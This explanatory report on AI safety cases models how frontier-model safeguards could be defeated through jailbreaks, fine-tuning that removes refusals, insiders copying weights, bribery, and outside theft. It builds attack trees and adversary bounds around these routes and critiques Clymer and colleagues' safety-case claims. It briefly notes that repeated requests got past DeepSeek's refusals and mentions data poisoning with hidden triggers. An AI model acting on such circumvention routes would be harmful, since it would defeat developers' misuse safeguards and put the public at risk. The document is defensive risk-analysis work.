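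A claim that covers only novices therefore depends on stopping much stronger adversaries too. The developer can show by red-teaming that novices don't get past its API safeguards, but it also has to protect the weights from everyone whose stolen copy could end up with a novice. AI Lab Watch recommended SL3 security for the models of August 2025 because criminals might steal and publish them. It said that real assurance would take SL5, but that no company should build SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to rush.

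### From the thief to the novice

For a theft to make novices more dangerous, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody steals the weights.
2. The thief sells, shares, publishes or loses them.
3. A copy reaches a novice who wants to misuse it.
4. The novice gets the model running without its safeguards.
5. The model is more helpful than anything else the novice could use.

Stealing the weights and passing them on are steps under an AND node. RAND's scores give some idea of who could manage the theft, but there is much less evidence about what the thief would do next. AI Lab Watch offers no evidence that a state would release stolen weights, and a state has good reasons not to. The model is worth more to it while its rivals have no copy, publication could expose the theft, and its enemies could use the published model. But a state might publish the weights to ruin the developer's business.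 It could also leak them by accident, and that risk grows with every agency and contractor that receives a copy.

Criminals have a more obvious motive to pass on a stolen copy, since many of them make money by selling stolen goods. A less capable thief can therefore add as much to the risk of a leak as a state does. Suppose a state has a 20% chance per year of stealing the weights and a 5% chance of then letting them reach the public, while a crime syndicate has a 2% chance of stealing them and a 50% chance of then selling or publishing them. Each adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a public leak. A developer that ignored the state because the state doesn't need the model would miss half of that risk.

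Something similar may already have happened through distillation. In July 2026, US officials accused Chinese companies of using it to copy abilities from Claude and ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. One of the accused was Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). If the officials are right, abilities that two American companies kept behind an API are now partly available without one. However, Transformer adds that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to publish its model, so the case is weak evidence about what an intelligence service would do with stolen weights.

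A novice can easily get a copy if the weights are on a public website. If the thief sells them privately, the novice has to find the seller, pay, and trust that the file is genuine.

Running the model would not cost very much. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), processing 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at Anthropic's advertised prices. Someone running a stolen copy would probably be less efficient than Anthropic. But even at ten times the price, the $30,000 budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice would pay for about 3.5 billion tokens, far more than the novice would need for the three answers a day they can use. A frontier model is too large for a home computer, so the novice would have to rent servers and set up the software. Someone more skilled could do this once and sell access to others.

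### How long the copy adds danger

A stolen model keeps its capabilities, so a copy that can help with a biological weapon today can still do so in five years. But the copy adds less risk as other models catch up, and a novice gains little from it once an open-weight model is equally capable. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough estimate of how long a theft matters.

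| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The general estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day in its 2026 analysis, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have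 the higher estimated score, the lag rose from four months to six.

The cautious figure depends on what the analyst wants to claim. A defender of hospital networks should plan for the shorter lag, because capable attackers may arrive sooner. A developer arguing that its model adds nothing to what people can already download should use the longer lag, because it needs to show that open-weight models have caught up.

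The true lag may be longer than either figure. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. Epoch also counts only models with enough public results, and leading companies don't always release their best models, which a thief inside their networks could steal.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on two kinds of cyber test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of the simulated attacks was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence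 because it had fewer of them and nobody was defending the simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen, and AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match them as quickly. Later results suggest that they may not. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate of the cyber lag, 6 to 7 months, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

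None of these figures measures the lag for biological weapons, which are the main concern in many safety arguments. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A developer whose bound concerns biology would have to test the best open-weight models on biology.

Suppose the lag is six months. If a thief takes a model two months after its release, the copy adds danger for about four months. If the thief takes it from the developer's servers three months before release, the copy adds danger for nine months. The developer still has to guard against theft after the six months are over, because by then it will probably have a newer model that is just as far ahead.

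A model that has fallen behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

### Can people misuse this model, and does it add risk?

Whether other developers' models belong in the attack tree depends on the adversary's goal at the root. If the goal is to get harmful help from one particular model, other models such as Kimi K3 aren't routes to it. If any AI model will do, every other model is a branch under the OR node, and the weakest path may be an open-weight model with hardly any safeguards. For instance, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive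 cyber work at all.

A developer has to assess both whether people can misuse its model and whether the model adds to the risk that already exists. Suppose a novice has a 0.2% chance of building a weapon without AI, a 2% chance with the best open-weight model, and a 3% chance with a new closed model whose safeguards have failed. The new model adds 2.8 percentage points compared with no AI, and 1 point compared with the open-weight model. If an open-weight model later reaches 3%, the closed model adds nothing to the existing risk, although the novice is 15 times as likely to build a weapon as without AI.

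The second comparison is useful for deciding what one company should do, but it can hide the total increase in risk. If three developers each release an equally dangerous model without safeguards, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though the three together are responsible for the whole increase.

Company frameworks use different baselines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects passages from twelve of them. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. With these fixed baselines, a dangerous model doesn't look safer just because a rival has released another one. Meta's thresholds instead depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat,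 so a rival's release could keep a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Weaker safeguards when a rival is already dangerous

Some companies reserve the right to reduce their own safeguards if another developer does without them. AI Lab Watch compared the wording in August 2025:

| Framework | What the other developer has done | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | adjust its own safeguards for that capability | confirm this rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer |
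| Anthropic, version 2.2 | passed a capability threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, so that it poses a serious risk | lower its required safeguards | acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, as quoted in August 2025 | not adopted similar protocols | decide not to adopt its own | none in the clause |

AI Lab Watch found no such clause in xAI's framework.

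Some of this wording has changed, or may have changed, since. OpenAI's clause comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026. Anthropic has replaced version 2.2, and its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind's framework had reached version 3.0 by December 2025, according to METR.

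The main argument for these clauses is that safeguards hinder legitimate users and may stop preventing much misuse. If anyone can download equally good help with a cyberattack, a company that blocks the same help mostly inconveniences security teams with legitimate questions. A company that admits this in advance is also more honest than one that makes an absolute promise and later breaks it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes a similar argument about Anthropic's rewritten policy, that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow.

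OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that each company judges for itself whether its rival is dangerous enough to justify changing its own safeguards, and whether that change is harmless enough. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards in turn. GovAI worries that other companies might similarly use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

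OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to remain more protective than the other developer. But if the other developer has published its weights with no working safeguards, almost any safeguard would satisfy that condition. The requirement not to increase overall risk is stricter, and it should stop a company from relaxing its safeguards when the rival's model is dangerous but less capable than its own. In mid-2026, for example, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work, but CAISI rated it significantly below the strongest closed US models, so OpenAI could not have used it to argue that removing the cyber safeguards from its own best model would add no risk.

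A company would also be wise to relax its weight security later than its API safeguards, if at all. It can't undo a theft that happens while its security is weaker, and a stronger attacker may have been waiting for that opportunity.

### Stolen know-how

A thief can also help others catch up without taking any weights, by stealing the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights" and list 44 ways to obtain them in a July 2026 RAND report. Most come from RAND's earlier list of ways to obtain weights. The six new ones include questioning employees in casual conversation, recruiting former employees for their knowledge, and reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder.

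These attacks need less ability than most thefts of weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered several of the 44 attacks feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including those that exploit exposed passwords and those involving former employees. Such attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes.

An amateur who learns a better way to train a model can't do much with it alone, since training takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. But the amateur could sell the idea to a company that has all three. Stolen insights may therefore have to pass from a weak thief to a stronger developer before they become dangerous, unlike stolen weights, which become dangerous to the public when a strong thief passes them to weaker people. However, some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team to apply to an open-weight model.

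The gain for a well-resourced buyer can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that was a year behind and stole the missing year of progress would need only about a third as much computing power, but it would still have to get that third. According to leaked comments reported by Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Even if stolen methods cut his requirement to a third, he would have had less than a quarter of the chips he needed.

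Theft of a developer's insights can shorten the time for which its API and weight-security claims matter, but it leaves both claims intact because it does not make the developer's own model easier to misuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. A crime syndicate that could not steal the model might still steal the methods behind it and sell them to a rival with enough chips. If the rival then published its own model, novices could get comparable help months earlier than they would after the usual lag.

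## Combining the routes into one adversary bound

Tests and expert estimates produce separate results for each route. To make one claim about the model, the developer has to combine these results into an adversary bound, the set of adversary classes that the developer claims the model's protections can withstand.

### The intersection rule

The analyst lists the adversary classes and the routes, then writes down, for each route, which classes its defences withstand. The bound consists of the classes that appear on every list. If W₁ is the set of classes withstood on the first route, W₂ the set for the second, and so on, the bound is the intersection of these sets:

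bound = W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

The root of the tree is an OR node, so an adversary class that succeeds on any one route is outside the bound. Improving a single route, for example with better classifiers, therefore adds a class to the bound only if the defences on all the other routes already withstand that class.

A developer using RAND's grades might find that its jailbreak defences withstand OC1 to OC3, its fine-tuning checks withstand OC1 and OC2, and its weight security withstands OC1 to OC4. Only OC1 and OC2 fall within all three ranges. Taking the lowest of the three top grades, OC2, gives the same answer because each class in RAND's grades has all the abilities of the classes below it.

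RAND chose to rank attackers in grades so that readers could roughly compare threats. It advises readers to adapt their defences if the attackers they worry about don't match any of the grades.

### Why adversaries don't form a ladder

Employees with access to the weights are the clearest example of attackers who don't fit. In this invented case, a developer has assessed three classes on four routes:

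| Class | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning | Insider | Outside theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with $30,000 | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Criminal gang with $1 million | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Employee who can copy the weights | stopped | stopped | gets through | stopped |

The bound contains the novice and the gang but not the employee. The employee may be poor and know nothing about hacking, but has a login that the gang lacks. (For now, assume that the gang can't bribe anyone.)

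Any ranking of the employee and the gang can mislead. An analyst who ranks them by money would put the employee below the gang and wrongly conclude that defences strong enough for the gang also stop the employee. Ranking the employee above the gang works in this example, but not for a developer that supervises its staff closely and protects its servers badly. If the two share a rung, as they do in RAND's OC3, the developer in this example can't claim to withstand that rung, even though it stops the gang on every route. RAND's SL3 includes all the measures needed against anyone in OC3, which is cautious, but the scale gives a developer no credit for stopping only the gangs.

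The classes form a partial order. One class ranks below another only if the stronger class has everything the weaker one has, so some classes can't be ranked against each other. *Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (Rothstein-Morris, Sun and Chattopadhyay, 2019) applies this idea to electronic circuits, describing an attacker by the set of components the attacker controls. Someone who controls components A and B is more capable than someone who controls only A, but neither can be ranked against someone who controls only C.

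The example circuit has three components, which gives eight possible attackers, from one who controls nothing to one who controls everything. Two of the circuit's requirements both fail if the attacker controls either of two particular components, and both hold otherwise. An attacker who succeeds would also succeed with more components, so the analyst only has to find the smallest successful attackers. Here there are two, each controlling a single component. This shortcut saves more work as systems grow, since ten components would give 1,024 possible attackers.

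An AI developer could describe its bound in the same way, by listing the smallest combinations of resources that would defeat its defences. The list might include:

- $40,000 and access to the fine-tuning service
- a login that can request the weights, and a colleague who approves requests without checking them
- tools for breaking into the network, and a way to get the weights out unnoticed

An adversary is inside the bound if they lack at least one item from every combination. The list of combinations also makes alliances easier to spot. If one employee can request the weights and another approves requests carelessly, each may be harmless alone, but together they could steal the model. The analyst has to treat such an alliance as a separate class of adversary.

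Rothstein-Morris and colleagues stress that a security guarantee holds only for the attackers considered in the proof and for weaker ones. Their example is Diffie-Hellman, which two computers use to agree on a secret key for a conversation. It protects that key from an attacker who has stolen the computers' long-term keys, but not from one who can steal the conversation key itself. Likewise, a test in which ordinary employees fail to reach the weights is no evidence about employees with permission to use them.

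Some analysts combine several factors into one rating to keep a single scale. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, does this for attacks on hardware security devices. Its factors include the time an attack needs, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the device, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity. A combined rating makes it easy to compare attacks by the same kind of attacker. But if copying the model weights is rated as difficult mainly because outsiders have no access, the rating is wrong for an employee who has access, so the analyst needs a separate rating for each class of attacker.

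Even attackers with the same resources can have different chances of success. *Quantitative Security Risk Modeling and Analysis with RisQFLan* (2021) simulated several attackers on one tree in which the order of the steps mattered. An attacker who knew a correct order always succeeded, one who chose steps at random succeeded slightly more than 60% of the time, and one who tended to choose badly succeeded about 40% of the time. An attacker who chose at random but could undo mistakes always succeeded too, though more slowly. If a guide to an attack becomes public, an analyst may therefore have to move a class of attackers out of the bound even though its members have gained no money or access.

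### What one class can buy from another

The gang in the table has $1 million, so it may be able to bribe an employee after all. If someone with the right login will copy the weights for $400,000, the gang succeeds on the insider route and only the novice remains in the bound. The analyst has to credit each class with whatever it can buy from the others before intersecting the sets. The novice can also buy help, such as a jailbreak that took an expert a week to find.

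The ladder is more accurate when adversaries can buy capabilities. If everything were for sale at a known price, a richer adversary could do anything a poorer one could, and the analyst could rank all adversaries by budget. An attack tree with a cost at every leaf assumes this. The assumption is fairly realistic for jailbreaks and software exploits, which people buy and sell.

A budget is a less realistic measure of whether an attacker can get help from trusted employees. A gang has to find someone with access, approach them without getting reported, and check that the file they hand over is genuine. Some employees would refuse any bribe. Others might help a cause they believe in for free, so a poor extremist group with a sympathiser on the staff could get a file that a rich gang couldn't buy. RAND puts bribes and cooperation in the same attack vector, but a budget measures only an attacker's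 ability to pay bribes.

Willingness to take risks is also hard to buy. Schneier points out that some terrorists are prepared to die for their goal. The threat of prison might keep a wealthy criminal away from a route without discouraging those terrorists at all.

### A worked tree

The tree below gives the cost, in thousands of dollars, of each step for an outsider who can buy whatever they need. All the numbers are invented.

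- Get harmful help from the model: 40
  - Jailbreak: 65
    - Find a universal jailbreak: 60
    - Open accounts and replace banned ones: 5
  - Fine-tuning access: 40
    - Pass as a legitimate customer: 15
    - Get harmful training past the developer's checks: 25
  - Insider: 750
    - Bribe an employee who can request the weights: 400
    - Get the request approved and the copy out: 300
    - Run the model: 50
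  - Outside theft: 3,050
    - Break into the network: 2,000
    - Get the weights out without being noticed: 1,000
    - Run the model: 50

The steps on each route add up, and the root takes the value of the cheapest route, which is fine-tuning. The next table follows the root through three changes, each added to the ones before it:

| Situation | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning | Insider | Outside theft | Leaked copy | Root |
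|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65 | 40 | 750 | 3,050 | none | 40 |
| The developer improves its classifiers | 505 | 40 | 750 | 3,050 | none | 40 |
| It also withdraws fine-tuning | 505 | closed | 750 | 3,050 | none | 505 |
| Somebody leaks a copy | 505 | closed | 750 | 3,050 | 50 | 50 |

Making a jailbreak almost eight times as expensive doesn't change the root unless the developer also closes the fine-tuning route, which adversaries would otherwise use. Withdrawing fine-tuning without improving the classifiers would have raised the root only from 40 to 65. The two measures add 0 and 25 separately but 465 together, so a manager who compared each proposal on its own with the current system would undervalue both.

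The leak then removes most of the gain. Running the model is the last step of both weight routes, and anyone who finds a leaked copy pays only for that step. The developer cannot raise the root's cost above 50 by making jailbreaks or burglary more expensive.

Whether the novice with $30,000 could use the leaked model depends on the cost of running it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models requires resources and expertise, which concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors. That supports a high cost estimate. But AI companies charge low prices for tokens, so a novice might pay far less than $50,000 if somebody else set up the servers. If the cost were $25,000, the novice could afford it and would be outside the bound.

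A developer that reports only the cheapest route can't tell how close the others are in cost. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show how to calculate the few cheapest attacks at once, which takes little extra effort in a small tree. Here, the initial costs are 40, 65, 750 and 3,050. To raise the cost of the cheapest attack, the developer should deal with both API routes before spending more on weight security, because the costs jump sharply after 65.

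Broad adversary classes can hide progress. In every row of the table, judging by money alone, the developer withstands RAND's OC2 (up to $10,000) but not OC3 (up to $1 million). Yet raising the root from 40 to 505 would keep out a group with $200,000.

The costs also depend on who is attacking. An employee who can request the weights doesn't have to bribe anyone for access, so the insider route costs 350 instead of 750. If a colleague approves the request out of trust and nobody notices the copy leaving, the cost may be only the 50 for running the model. A state that already has tools for breaking into the network might pay 200 for that step instead of 2,000, which would bring the cost of outside theft to 1,250. The analyst should recalculate the tree for each class of attacker. When the tree measures cost, a class belongs in the bound only if its cheapest route costs more than its members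 can spend.

### How likely it is that some route succeeds

A route's cost alone doesn't determine how many people use it, so the analyst needs probabilities to estimate how often misuse happens. Let the chance that somebody succeeds within a year in the original tree be 0.02 by jailbreak, 0.03 by fine-tuning, 0.004 through an insider and 0.001 by outside theft. These figures are also invented.

The chance that at least one route succeeds depends on how the routes are related, but it has limits that don't:

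largest single probability ≤ chance that some route succeeds ≤ sum of the probabilities

Here the limits are 0.03 and 0.055. The chance can't be below 0.03, because success by fine-tuning alone is that likely. It would be exactly 0.03 if the other routes succeeded only in years when fine-tuning did too. It would reach 0.055 if no two routes ever succeeded in the same year. If the routes are independent, the chance is

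1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.996 × 0.999) ≈ 0.054

The figure that assumes independence is close to the upper limit because two unlikely events rarely happen in the same year. The limits are further apart with more routes or higher probabilities. Ten routes with a 7% chance each give a range from 7% to 70%. The true figure is at most the largest probability multiplied by the number of routes, so with four routes the largest probability understates it by at most a factor of four.

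Each limit suits a different kind of attacker. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of methods related to attack trees, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) describe two attackers proposed by Ronald Yager. One tries every action until something works, and the other tries only the one most likely to succeed. Yager thought the first was usually unrealistic, so the largest probability may be the better estimate for a single group. A developer estimating the yearly risk from all adversaries should still use the combined figure, because different groups may choose different routes.

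When routes share a step, assuming independence can be cautious because it overstates the combined risk. Suppose an insider and an outside hacker each have a 50% chance of obtaining the weights inside the company, and both must then defeat the same limit on outgoing data, which fails in 20% of years. Each route has a 10% chance of success. Treating them as independent gives a combined chance of 19%, but the correct figure is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 15%, because neither can succeed in a year when the limit works. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains the same effect for accidental failures in machines. It recommends separating out any event common to every combination of failures, which gives a more accurate upper bound with almost no extra work.

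Within a route, the same assumption of independence can make the estimate too low, as with the two locks that one stolen key opens. Suppose the 0.001 for outside theft came from multiplying a 0.02 chance of breaking in by a 0.05 chance of getting the weights out. If everyone able to do the first could also do the second, the true chance would be 0.02, and the sum for all four routes would rise from 0.055 to 0.074. The upper limit therefore holds however the routes are related, but it may be too low if the probability of any route is underestimated. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes a real engineering example, in which earlier researchers found that an analysis of a pressure tank had underestimated its chance of failure by assuming that its components failed independently.

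The intersection rule can understate the total risk when each route is judged against its own probability threshold. Few defences stop everyone, so a developer might say that a route withstands a class of adversary if the class has less than a 5% chance per year of getting through. A class with a 4% chance on each of four routes would be inside the bound, but its chance of succeeding on at least one route would be about 15% if the routes were independent, and could be as high as 16% if they weren't. To keep the total within 5%, the developer could allow 1.25% for each route, or allow more for routes that are hard to defend and less for the others. If the allowances add up to 5%, the total can't exceed 5%, even if the routes aren't independent.

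### The cheapest route and the most harmful one

So far, every successful attack has counted equally. But stealing the weights may do more harm than a jailbreak, because the developer can't monitor or patch a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves also wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely.

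For the worked tree, let a successful API attack cause 1 unit of harm and a successful weight theft cause 50. These values are invented too. Multiplying each by the chance of success gives the expected harm per year:

| Route | Cost | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 65 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Fine-tuning | 40 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 10% |
| Insider | 750 | 0.004 | 50 | 0.20 | 67% |
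| Outside theft | 3,050 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 17% |

The insider route costs almost 19 times as much as fine-tuning and succeeds less than a seventh as often, yet it accounts for about two-thirds of the expected harm. Adding up the last column doesn't require the routes to be independent. The total of 0.30 is slightly too high only if the harms overlap, for instance if a jailbreak adds little harm once the stolen weights are public.

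The insider route outranks fine-tuning as long as a weight theft is more than 7.5 times as harmful as an API attack, well below the assumed ratio of 50. The ranking is more sensitive to the insider route's chance of success, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible it is to bribe or plant an employee. If that chance were 0.0004 instead of 0.004, the insider route's share of expected harm would fall to about one-sixth, and outside theft would be the largest source. Some researchers doubt that such figures are worth calculating. Kordy and colleagues quote Brooke and Paige, who wrote that in computer security "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events".

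An analyst who distrusts the probabilities can still compare cost with damage. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) does this for a factory. A cyberattack that stops production costs the attacker 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door and planting a bomb costs 5 units and does $310,000 of damage, because it also destroys the production robot. The cyberattack is cheapest, but an attacker with 5 units can do the most damage with the bomb. An attacker with 3 units can do the most damage, $210,000, by carrying out the cyberattack and also forcing the door.

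In the worked AI tree, an adversary who chooses one route can do 1 unit of harm with $40,000 and 50 units with $750,000. Jailbreaks and outside theft can be left out of this comparison because another route does the same harm for less money. After the developer improves its classifiers and withdraws fine-tuning, the cheapest API attack costs $505,000. An adversary who could afford that would need only $245,000 more to steal the weights through an insider and do 50 times as much harm. The developer therefore has a reason to make the insider route more expensive at the same time as it strengthens the API safeguards.

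Attacks that don't reach the root can also do harm. Forcing the factory door does $10,000 of damage even if the attacker then gives up. Someone who breaks into an AI developer's network without reaching the weights might take customer data or research methods. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore assign damage to every node in the tree.

Their analysis is harder to compute than the cheapest attack, and they proved that even a simple version of the problem is NP-complete. For trees without shared steps, their method cut the calculation time from several hours to less than a tenth of a second. They could also handle shared steps if every step was certain to succeed, but they left trees with both shared and uncertain steps as an open problem. A tree with four routes is small enough to work out by hand, but one that included all of RAND's attack vectors, with uncertain and shared steps,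 would fall under that open problem.

### Which calculation to use

An analyst can use one tree to answer several questions. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) presents a formal language for this and tries it on a water network. The queries include whether an attacker can get into the system for less than 35 units of cost, and how much the cheapest way of contaminating the water would cost if one of the steps cost 40. For the worked tree as it was at the start, the main questions and answers are:

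| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer keep out an outsider with $30,000? | compare the budget with every route | yes, if money is the only obstacle |
| How much does an outsider need to get in? | lowest cost | $40,000 |
| How likely is it that somebody succeeds this year? | between the largest probability and the sum | 0.03 to 0.055 |
| Which route causes the most expected harm? | probability × harm | insider |
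| What is the most harm one route can do for $500,000? | highest harm within the budget | 1 unit |

The answers can lead to different decisions. Say the developer can afford either to withdraw fine-tuning or to halve the chance of a successful theft through an insider, and that adversaries who lose a route give up instead of trying another:

| Measure | Cheapest route | Upper limit on yearly chance of success | Expected harm |
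|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.055 | 0.30 |
| Withdraw fine-tuning | 65 | 0.025 | 0.27 |
| Halve the insider risk | 40 | 0.053 | 0.20 |

A developer has to withdraw fine-tuning before it can claim that outsiders with $50,000 can't get the model's help. If it instead wants to prevent as much harm as possible, it should reduce the insider risk, even though the cheapest route would still cost the same.

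## How published safety arguments join the two claims

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues ends in a conclusion about a whole AI assistant, that it does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above an acceptable level. The tests behind this conclusion cover only the API. Three claims connect the tests to the conclusion, here in paraphrase:

- C1: The assistant can raise the risk above the acceptable level only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
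- C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that pathway stays below the acceptable level.
- C3: The safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment.

A pathway here is a way of causing harm, such as writing a computer virus, while a route is a way of getting the model's help. Several routes can lead to the same pathway. For example, a novice could write the virus with answers from a jailbroken API or a stolen copy of the model.

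Of the 20 items of evidence in the case, 17 support C2, including the hiring and payment of the red team, the separate test of account bans and the experts' estimates for the uplift model. Only one supports C1, the experts' assessment of tests of what the model can do. The other two support C3. They are the developer's policy of testing the assistant before and after release and correcting problems within a month, and a judgement that nobody outside the developer "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards".

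This division of effort makes sense in a paper about API safeguards. But because the conclusion covers the whole assistant, the other routes have to enter somewhere, and most of them enter through C1 and C3:

| Route | Claim it threatens | Evidence in the case |
|---|---|---|
| A novice finds or buys a jailbreak | C2 | red-teaming |
| A customer fine-tunes away the refusals | C2 | none, unless the red team has the same fine-tuning access |
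| An employee switches off safeguards or copies the weights | C3 | the developer's policies |
| A thief passes the weights to a novice | C3 | a judgement about outsiders' motives and abilities |
| A skilled group uses the model, hosted or stolen | C1 | tests of the model's capabilities |

### How a theft can slip between the claims

Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to remove any safeguards from the developer's deployment. The classifiers keep running on the developer's servers, so C3 remains true as written while a novice uses the stolen copy without them. If "the assistant" in C2 includes stolen copies, the theft makes C2 false, but none of the evidence for C2 concerns those copies. A reviewer who checked the three claims separately could approve them all and overlook the possibility of theft.

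The judgement about motives is also weaker than it looks. A thief who wants only money may still sell the stolen model to a novice, even if few people want to strip a model's safeguards in order to help novices build weapons. Clymer and colleagues argue similarly about data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the training data to make the model misbehave later. They consider such tampering implausible because nobody likely to do it would want to help novices develop pathogens. The argument is stronger for data poisoning, since a hidden trigger helps only people who know about it, while anyone who has stolen weights can use them.

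This judgement refers only to actors outside the developer, so it doesn't cover insiders. The developer's policies set out when to test the assistant and how fast to respond, but they don't limit what an employee can copy or switch off.

The fast response is less useful against theft, because restricting access to the API after a month would not affect a leaked copy. Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a total safeguard failure, in which the developer had three months to act, fits a leaked copy fairly well because it assumes that the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. If novices obtained the copy as easily as a public jailbreak, the risk would pass the acceptable level after about three months, even if the developer restricted the API.

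C1 has a different problem. The summary of the case mentions novices in C1, but the full version doesn't. With novices included, C1 implies that the model adds no serious risk by helping anyone more skilled. Capability tests can support this if they show that experts learn little from the model. But the tests can't show that experts are unable to access it, so C1 weakens once experts can learn more from a more capable model.

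### C3 written out in full

To cover theft and insiders, C3 has to be about who can use the model without safeguards, wherever the model is running. A repaired version might be:

- C3: No adversary in the named classes will be able to use the model without safeguards at least as strong as those tested for C2, for as long as an unprotected copy would add significant risk.
  - C3.1: Testers with every kind of access that the developer offers, including fine-tuning and exempted accounts, need at least as long to get harmful help as the testers in C2.
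  - C3.2: Outsiders in the named classes cannot obtain the weights, either alone or with help they can afford.
  - C3.3: No employee, contractor or worker at a partner company can copy the weights or switch off the safeguards alone. Nor can anyone who bribes, threatens or hacks one of them.
  - C3.4: Attackers who are strong enough to steal the weights anyway are unlikely to let a copy reach the named classes.
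  - C3.5: The risk that remains after C3.1 to C3.4, added to the risk that remains after C2, is below the acceptable level.

The developer could support C3.1 with more red-teaming, and C3.2 with penetration tests and an outside review of its security. It would have to support C3.3 by counting the people who can access the weights or the safeguards, and by letting a red team work from one of their accounts. C3.4 is the hardest to support, because almost nobody has evidence about what a state would do with stolen weights.

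C3.5 needs numbers. Let q be the chance that an unprotected copy is available to novices in a given year. The expected uplift for that year is then

(1 − q) × uplift with safeguards + q × uplift without safeguards

In the invented example used earlier for the uplift model, the assistant added 50 deaths a year with safeguards and 185 without them. If q is 10%, the expected uplift is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 185 = 63.5 deaths a year. A developer with a limit of 60 would meet it on the API evidence alone, but not after counting theft. To meet the limit, it would have to reduce q to about 7% or improve its classifiers.

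Even if better classifiers reduced the uplift through the API to zero, the leaked copy would still contribute 18.5 deaths a year, so no improvement to the API safeguards would be enough to meet a limit of 15. The formula slightly overstates the risk in the first year because it treats any leak as if it happened on 1 January. It understates the risk in later years if the developer counts only new leaks, since old copies stay in circulation.

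### The two halves of ASL-3

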